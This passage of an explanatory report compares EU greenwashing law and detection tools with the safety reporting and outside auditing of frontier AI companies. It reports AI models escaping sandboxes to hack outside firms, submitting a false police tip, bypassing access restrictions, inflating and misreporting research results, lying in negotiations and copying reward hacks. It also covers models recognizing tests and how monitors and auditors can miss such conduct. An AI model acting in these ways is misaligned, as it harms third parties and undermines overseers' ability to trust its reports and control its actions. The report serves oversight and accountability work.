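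Enforcement is slow. European consumer groups complained about the airlines in June 2023, and the European Commission announced the airlines' commitments in November 2025, according to Dutch News' *KLM and 20 other airlines commit to stop misleading green claims* (2025). KLM's Danish ad had been off the air for well over two years when the court ruled on it.

### The EU rules since September 2026

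The EU has tried to avoid some of these arguments by banning certain claims in advance. Its Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, which has applied since September 27, 2026, has four main rules on green claims:

- A company can't use generic words such as "eco-friendly" unless it can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance.
- It can't call a product climate neutral because it bought offsets, however good the credits are.
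- It can't make promises about its future environmental performance without a detailed, independently verified plan.
- It can't use a sustainability label unless a public authority created the label or an independent certification scheme supports it.

The second rule would prohibit Apple's watch claim without anyone examining leases, satellite maps or baselines. It also bans claims based on the minority of credits that are real, which is an acceptable drawback if consumers and courts can't tell which credits are real. But the rule covers only products and services, so Apple's claim about its corporate emissions would still need a case-by-case judgment under the EU's older consumer law.

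*What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026) explains that a promise like TotalEnergies' would now need an independently verified plan. This puts the burden on the company when it makes the promise, before a court can know whether the company will keep it. A verifier can check that the plan has a budget and interim targets, but not that the company will follow it. If companies choose and pay their verifiers, the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat could recur.

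The directive covers what companies tell consumers. According to the law firm Steptoe, annual sustainability reports are generally exempt because they are addressed to investors, but the rules apply to anything a company quotes from its report in an advertisement.

Enforcement may be uneven. RPC's *Green claims update* (2026) reports that the Commission took action against 20 of the EU's 27 member states for missing the March deadline to notify it that they had put the directive into national law. Accounts of the penalty differ. Carbon Market Watch describes fines for widespread violations of at least 4 percent of a company's annual turnover in the country concerned, while Clancy describes 4 percent of revenue from the related product. For a company that sells hundreds of products, the first fine could be hundreds of times larger.

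In 2023 the European Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, to set out how companies must prove specific claims, but it has stalled. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, writes that only half of the two-part system survived and that companies have no clear way of proving their claims are true. "Made with 30 percent less energy" is specific enough to escape the ban on generic words, but two companies could calculate that figure from different starting years or different stages of production. ESG ratings agencies disagree for similar reasons. Without an agreed method, an honest company may decide it is safer to make no claims.

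### Software that reads advertisements

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can order companies to change or withdraw ads but can't fine them. It no longer has to wait for complaints, and its AI-assisted monitoring system examined more than 7 million ads for a study that RPC summarizes. About 1 percent of the ads made green claims, and around three-quarters of those used broad or absolute terms such as "sustainable" or "carbon neutral".

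That suggests roughly 50,000 ads had wording that deserves a closer look, far more than complainants could find by listening to the radio. The system counted types of wording, so the figure doesn't show how many of those ads were false.

Rare claims are also hard to detect accurately. Suppose 70,000 of 7 million ads make green claims, and a system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other ads. It would flag about 69,000 ads that make no green claim, so almost half of its flags would be mistakes. People can discard these quickly by reading the ad, but checking whether a green claim is true takes much longer.

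Software helped the ASA find a Lufthansa ad, "Fly more sustainably", among more than 100,000 airline ads it monitored. To judge the ad, the ASA needed an explanation from Lufthansa. The airline said the words referred to fares that combined sustainable fuel, which it said cut flight emissions by 20 percent, with offsets for the other 80 percent. The ASA ruled against the ad because the ad left out these details.

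### Matching claims to evidence

Some researchers are trying to automate the next step. Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *EmeraldMind*, describe a system that checks a company's claim in three stages:

1. It identifies the company and the subject of the claim, such as a 30 percent cut in emissions.
2. It searches the company's ESG reports for relevant passages, and a database of facts extracted from them for related figures and goals.
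3. A language model labels the claim as greenwashing or not and gives its reasons, or declines to answer if the evidence is too thin.

The researchers tested it on 51 claims from an existing collection based on news reports and regulators' records. They also used a language model to write and label 620 more claims from news articles. The table compares the best version of the system with a language model that had no access to the reports. Both received a few worked examples.

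| Test | System | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered | Correct out of all claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 collected claims | Model alone | 69% | 100% | 31% |
| 51 collected claims | EmeraldMind | 24% | 92% | 71% |
| 620 generated claims | Model alone | 80% | 94% | 18% |
| 620 generated claims | EmeraldMind | 25% | 84% | 63% |

With access to the reports, the system answered much more often but somewhat less accurately. Declining to answer is often right, but it makes the accuracy figures hard to compare, because a system can look very accurate by answering only the easy questions. On the larger test, a program that called every claim honest would have been right 64 percent of the time, slightly more often than EmeraldMind was across all claims. On the claims it answered, EmeraldMind was right far more often than that.

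The larger test is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the same language model wrote the claims and decided which were greenwashing. A high score therefore partly measures agreement with that model.

A more basic limitation is that EmeraldMind's evidence comes from the companies' own reports. The system can catch a company whose advertising contradicts its ESG report, which is useful because different departments often write the two. But if a company puts the same false figure in both, the system will take the report as support for the advertisement.

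### Learning from the cases that came to light

A model trained on known greenwashing has a related problem, because its examples of false claims include only those that somebody exposed. Suppose a collection of 1,000 claims contains 100 false ones, and investigators have exposed a third of them, the rate Dyck and colleagues estimated for financial fraud. The collection will have about 33 claims labeled false and 967 labeled honest, and about 67 of those labeled honest will actually be false. A model that reproduces these labels will score 100 percent when tested against them, even though it misses all of the unexposed false claims.

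More examples of exposed greenwashing won't help if the hidden cases are different. Campaigners and regulators have mostly challenged public advertising with words like "carbon neutral", so a model may learn to rely on those words. A precise but invented emissions figure might look like the honest examples. Training on ESG ratings instead would teach the model to give higher scores for disclosure, as the ratings do.

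Even with better training, a model that sees only text can't always tell true green claims from false ones, because an honest company and a greenwashing one can publish the same sentence. Clumsy lies may contain contradictions or evasive wording, but a careful writer can remove these, and AI makes that easier.

Bose and Bouraoui (2026), in *The Price of Greenwashing*, examine companies' reported emissions rather than their prose. They train a model to predict an American company's emissions from financial data such as its size, investment and profits, then look for companies that report much less than predicted. They set a margin of error by measuring how far the predictions miss for companies with known figures. If the margin is wide enough to cover 90 percent of similar companies, about one in ten will fall outside it even if all of them are honest.

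Bose and Bouraoui found that companies with larger shortfalls later had lower market values and profits. Their conclusion that investors punish environmental deception goes too far, because a shortfall doesn't establish that anyone lied. A company that has replaced its old boilers may emit much less than the model predicts from its finances. The emissions figures come from an EPA registry that relies on facilities' own reports, so if a whole industry uses a formula that misses leaks, the model will learn to treat the low figures as normal.

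## AI companies' safety reports and their outside auditors

A regulator who doubts a factory's reported emissions can send someone to measure them. Safety reports from frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, are harder to check because the companies design most of the tests, run them on their own models and decide which results to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

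### What the companies report

An AI company's safety framework sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. A model safety report, often called a system card, describes the tests on one model. Companies also disclose some incidents in which a model did something it shouldn't have.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, is a fairly typical safety report. It covers how safely the model works on its own, whether it cheats on tests by finding shortcuts, and whether it could help someone make dangerous weapons. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

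AI companies first published these reports voluntarily, but two laws now require some of them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the EU rules by following a code of practice.

| Self-report | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code |
| --- | --- | --- |
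| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one | Goes to the regulator |
| Model safety report | Developers must publish one with each new frontier model | Goes to the regulator |
| Incidents | Developers must tell the state about critical ones, usually within 15 days | Developers must tell the regulator about serious ones |

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection were one in three, that penalty would deter only violations that gained a company less than about $333,000. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

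California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Companies that follow the EU code generally have to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and the European Commission can appoint experts to examine a model. SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly, as one involving death, injury, catastrophic harm or some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so companies can leave many lesser incidents unreported.

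### Do companies keep their commitments?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about meeting them. The average score was just over 50 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average for that was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

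A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since good security teams have reasons not to publish their methods. But the low scores show that the public couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept this promise.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes grades of AI companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 33 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. A panel of independent experts then graded seven companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is more capable than people.

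Experts can recognize an empty policy that would get credit on a yes-or-no checklist, but the grades they give also depend on their own views about what safety requires. Both scorecards rely on what companies disclose, which is also the main weakness of ESG ratings.

A company may also be wrong about its own practices. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had to correct one risk report in a later one. A scorecard would have had to accept the earlier report as accurate. The later report also described a separate failure. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors had obtained access to models they weren't supposed to use. For about two weeks, their access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had no filters to block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90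 minutes of learning about it, but it had needed an outside tip to find it.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. According to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it did too.

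Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. In one case the models stole data, and in another they planted malware. Nobody detected the break-ins when they happened. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task, but missed some that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across these in August while preparing files for METR, the outside evaluator. The missed transcripts included a fourth break-in, from January. METR did not find it, but Anthropic might not have looked there again if it hadn't been preparing to share its files.

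Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as serious.

This is some evidence that the search worked, but four cases make a small test. A search with an independent 50% chance of catching each such break-in would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. It could get a better estimate by having outsiders hide realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

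Freedman and Hadfield credit both companies for coming forward, but stress that the public knows about the break-ins "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". That claim fits the Anthropic cases better than the OpenAI case, where it is slightly too strong because Hugging Face had noticed something and could have gone public itself. Employees can also disclose problems. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

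Voluntary disclosure gives companies a reason not to look for problems, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. The number of incidents a company reports is therefore a poor measure of its safety unless outsiders also know how thoroughly it searched.

### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about open cases. Claude filled out and submitted the form as though it might have information about a killing.

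The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7. The police looked for it in the site's records, and found it, only after Anthropic told them.

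Two days later the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts the incidents into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching webpages.

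Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far in these groups had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It called most of them a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The company said it was changing Claude's training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

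The police objected to the false tip, saying that unsolved cases involve grieving families and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, also reports their complaint that months passed before they heard about it.

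The tip probably did little harm, because the site's spam filter blocked it and no detective spent time on it. If the filter had let it through, the same action by Claude could have sent the police after a false lead for weeks. "Minimal impact" describes the outcome, which is a weak guide to how risky the behavior was.

Eighty-one days passed between the tip and the notification. These dates don't show how much of that time Anthropic took to discover the tip and how much it then took to tell anyone. It would help if companies published both the date they discovered an incident and the date they disclosed it, so that readers could tell whether a delay came from poor monitoring or slow disclosure.

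The police had an independent record of the tip but no reason to look for it until Anthropic told them. They could then confirm what had happened without relying on the company. An auditor could instead start with outside records, collecting suspicious submissions from website owners and checking whether the AI companies had reported them. This would work only if the owners could tell which company's AI had made each submission.

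Outsiders had less chance to check the other cases. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, saying that some had asked it to and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems, but it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. A State Department spokesman later said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). That incident prompted the first action of a new White House task force on AI, which told AI companies to report such behavior. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

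### Auditors by December 31

The task force grew out of an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

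The accord had no dates, so on December 3 the White House and the companies agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
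| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models don't access technical systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor in Gujarat could compare a smoke reading with a legal limit, but nobody has set a comparable limit for unexpected access. Under the accord, the companies will write their own standards.

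Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies need safety to earn trust. That is a fair commercial reason to hire an auditor, but a weaker reason to hire a strict one, because customers will rarely be able to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

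### Who would choose the auditor

The table compares the accord with the three other current approaches to outside checks on the points that mattered most in the Gujarat audits. "Probably" marks an inference from how each scheme is supposed to work.

| Approach | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | What the auditor may see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | The company | Probably the company | Probably the company | No stated minimum |
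| Brundage and colleagues | Probably the company, under rules against shopping around | They want alternatives to payment by the company | Standard terms would probably limit the company's power | Confidential records, models and staff, depending on the level |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably the company, from licensed bodies | Probably the company | Probably the company, while the government controls licenses | Probably enough to judge the company's safety framework |
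| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Probably the government | Probably the government | The evaluators would work inside the company |

Under the accord, a company that dislikes its auditor's findings could apparently hire another, as the SEC alleged Vale did. The board committee might help if its independent members hired and dismissed the auditor, because the managers who run the controls couldn't then remove a strict one by themselves. American law already gives a similar committee that job for financial auditors. But directors also want the company to do well, so this would only reduce the conflict of interest.

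### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed plan for outside audits of AI companies. They want auditors to use nonpublic information to verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. Outside evaluations today usually depend on private contracts, and the company can influence when they happen, what they cover and what the evaluators publish. For example, Anthropic made redactions to METR's recent study. Outside researchers have also begun to test how well AI companies monitor their own systems.

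The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust:

1. At level 1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. This matches the best current practice.
2. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the organization as a whole.
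3. At level 3, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted.
4. At level 4, the auditor checks continuously and can rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. So even if every leading company reached level 2, their auditors could not rule out that the companies had deceived them.

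The step from level 1 to level 2 would still be valuable. An auditor who tested only the public version of Mythos Preview would have been unlikely to discover that contractors could use it without filters. One who examined the whole company could have asked for a list of every place the model was running, compared it with computing records and interviewed the staff responsible. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to records of computing use, the training process, the inside of the models and the company's decisions, with more access at higher levels.

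Companies have good reason to keep some of this confidential, because a leaked security report could help a thief. The plan would let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. Under the plan, AI could also summarize documents that auditors can't read directly. That seems risky if the company's own model writes the summary, because the auditor would then be using one self-report to check another.

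To keep auditors independent, the plan would require them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would discourage companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and might gain business from the plan, though they also know where current evaluations fall short.

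Audits also go out of date. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 was nine months old when the model sent its false tip. Under the plan, a finding would expire when its assumptions no longer held, and a serious incident or new release would trigger another review.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards could do harm, because AI changes too quickly and competing standards multiply. In early 2023, for example, a program called AutoGPT turned models that only wrote text into agents that pursued tasks over many steps, a use that the designers of earlier safety tests had not anticipated. Manheim and colleagues proposed a permanent board that would keep revising the standards, partly to stop audits from becoming "safety washing". The accord has no such board, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

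### Licensed auditors and government evaluators

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license independent verification organizations. Freedman and Hadfield explain that these organizations would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Both expect the law to create a market for this work and to move expertise out of the AI companies. Insurers could then use the verification results to price the risks. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification.

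Licensing would keep out incompetent auditors, and the threat of losing a license could deter dishonest ones. But Gujarat's regulator had similar powers, which did little good while the plants chose and paid the auditors. Licensing would probably work better if the government also assigned the auditors, or repeated some of their tests without warning.

Freedman and Hadfield compare AI companies with Boeing, which doesn't decide alone whether a new aircraft is ready to fly. But American regulators have long delegated much of that certification work to Boeing's own employees, including on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice.

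The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The liability rule could matter as much as the evaluators. If a model's false tip sent the police on an expensive search, the company would have a financial reason to prevent another, whether or not its auditor was strict.

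An AI company couldn't replace a government evaluator it disliked, which removes the main weakness of the accord. But politicians might pressure evaluators, for example, to go easy on a favored company or hard on one that had criticized the president. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also grow close to its staff or hope for jobs there, so they would need the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for private auditors.

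As of December 4, 2026, neither bill was law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The first auditors under the accord are due on December 31.

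## What AI agents report about their own work

Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads some of the company's research, so an auditor there will sometimes have to rely on an AI agent's account of its own work. In an AI-run organization, such accounts would make up most of the self-report.

Most of the evidence on whether AI agents' accounts of their own work are true comes from tests, not from AI-run organizations in operation. In a test, researchers can usually compare what the agent wrote with a full record of what it did.

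### Research results that agents inflated

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. The evaluators compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own past mistakes.

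Neither model's method came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of that gain, but it also slowed training, and some of its gain came from breaking the task's rules. After correcting for both, the evaluators put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models' write-ups implied that they had succeeded.

The models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. Suppose a useless method scores 60 on average, and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will average about 61.5, which looks like progress, but the next run will probably score about 60.

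The evaluators could tell because they had transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning. Fable 5 had described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up left them out. The reasoning also showed that the models had taken their ideas from existing work, which the write-ups barely acknowledged.

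A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data. Its write-up didn't mention the human method, although Astra had searched the starting code for that method's name. Someone who read only the write-up might have thought Astra had invented the approach.

### Error, overstatement and deception

An agent that misreads its data and reports the wrong result has made an error. An agent that reports only the best of ten runs has overstated its result, even if every sentence in its report is true. An agent has deliberately deceived only if it had the correct information, used it, and still wrote something to create a false impression.

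The Epoch AI write-ups fall between overstatement and deception. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", which makes them selective truths like General Electric's advertising. But in the transcripts, both models recognized that the repeats would falsely raise their scores. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behavior.

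Poor research can also produce unsupported claims without any deception. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided but made little progress on the questions. The original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World. Reviewers complained of unsupported conclusions, and one thought the results came from "post hoc choices". People also make such choices without meaning to mislead anyone.

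False descriptions of code are easier to catch, but only if someone reads the code. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous blogger peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. Automatic graders marked some of its solutions as cheating. Fable's explanations gave different numbers from those in the code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did. Peralice calls this lying, but had first suspected bugs in the graders after skimming the explanations. The mismatch shows that the explanations were false, but not why Fable wrote them.

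### Training models to win customers

An AI agent can also become less truthful because its training rewards persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Each model wrote competing pitches from the same product description. Another AI model simulated 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose one.

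El and Zou then trained each model on the pitches most customers had preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The instructions told the models to stay truthful, but neither version rewarded them for it. A separate AI model checked the new pitches for claims that misrepresented the product.

| Model and training | Gain in share of customers won | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
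| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, choices only | 0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, choices only | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Those figures come from different versions of the training, and the 14 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, so the results don't show a simple trade-off between honesty and sales.

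In one example, the pitch for a protective watch case didn't mention the case's material before training. After training on customers' choices, the pitch included a vague claim of "high-quality materials". After training on their comments as well, the claim became "soft and flexible silicone", an invented detail that wasn't in the product description.

The model needn't have planned to deceive anyone, because the training works by selection. If customers like an invented detail, the pitch that contains it is more likely to be kept, and the model learns to write more like it. A human sales team could start making false claims in the same way if its managers copied every successful pitch without checking the facts.

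Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims persuaded people.

El and Zou also trained the models to win votes and attention on social media. Disinformation rose for both models in campaign messages, from 5 to 6 percent of messages before training to about 6 to 7 percent after. On social media, it rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for Llama. The models are much weaker than current ones, so the direction of the changes matters more than the rates.

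### AI agents that run vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has agents run a simulated business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

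The clearest false statements were to suppliers. In one negotiation, Fable 5 lied that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower", according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Opus 5 also lied about better offers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Opus 5 also ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds, which cost the customers money much as a false statement would have.

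In a competitive version of the test in July 2026, agents also misled their rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, while Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. Opus 5 earned about $7,000 in the competition, second to Sol's roughly $7,400. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest balance, $11,182. According to TechFeed, that figure was Opus 5's average in the solo test, so it is not evidence that breaking agreements is profitable.

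These tests can put agents under extreme pressure. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, reports that the competition's instructions for an earlier model threatened to shut down agents that earned too little. The tests also reveal little about what an agent would tell its owner, because the simulation records the bank balance itself and an agent probably can't raise its score by misreporting it.

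By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents made all the business decisions, and people helped with physical tasks such as restocking. This arrangement is close to an AI-run organization in form, but its customers probably had an unusual interest in AI, and running a vending machine involves little information worth hiding.

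### How cheating spreads among agents

In a company of AI agents, many copies of a model might read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat.

Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests required a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code that singled out test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it. A cheating agent could write a program that recognized the test's input and returned the wrong answer only then, much as a defeat device makes a car run cleanly only during an emissions test.

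The table shows how often agents running on one OpenAI model cheated, depending on what they could see. The figures come from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the tests had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
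| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Some agents took the acceptance of an earlier cheat as permission to repeat it. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Agents may also have copied cheats because the records showed them how to pass, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. In either case, an auditor who catches a cheat should probably remove it from the shared record as well as mark it as wrong, though Vaid did not test this.

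Even with no teammate's work to see, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions left that out.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning the team, but only early on. After a warning about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82 percent copied one that the tests had accepted. In one small-team experiment with an unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

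Whether agents reported the faulty test depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This is some evidence that AI agents can act as whistleblowers. But if an organization runs all its agents on one model, that choice of model may determine whether it has thousands of potential whistleblowers or almost none.

It is less clear how long the habit of cheating lasts. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of the experiments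 used programming problems with one faulty test.

### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests, but a language model can detect a test without such programming because it can read the instructions and pick up signs that a situation is artificial.

The simplest way to look for test recognition is to tell the model it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. On one task that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The exact figures are tentative because they come from one task in a study that took a couple of days. A model that already suspects a test could also behave well without the added line, which would hide part of the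 effect.

Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, these signs were linked to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic gave little idea of how much recognizing a test changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit results for the effect.

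More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., April 2026) described simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. But by October, researchers at the same institute had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of part of another study because it recognized the simulation too often.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to the assessment, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

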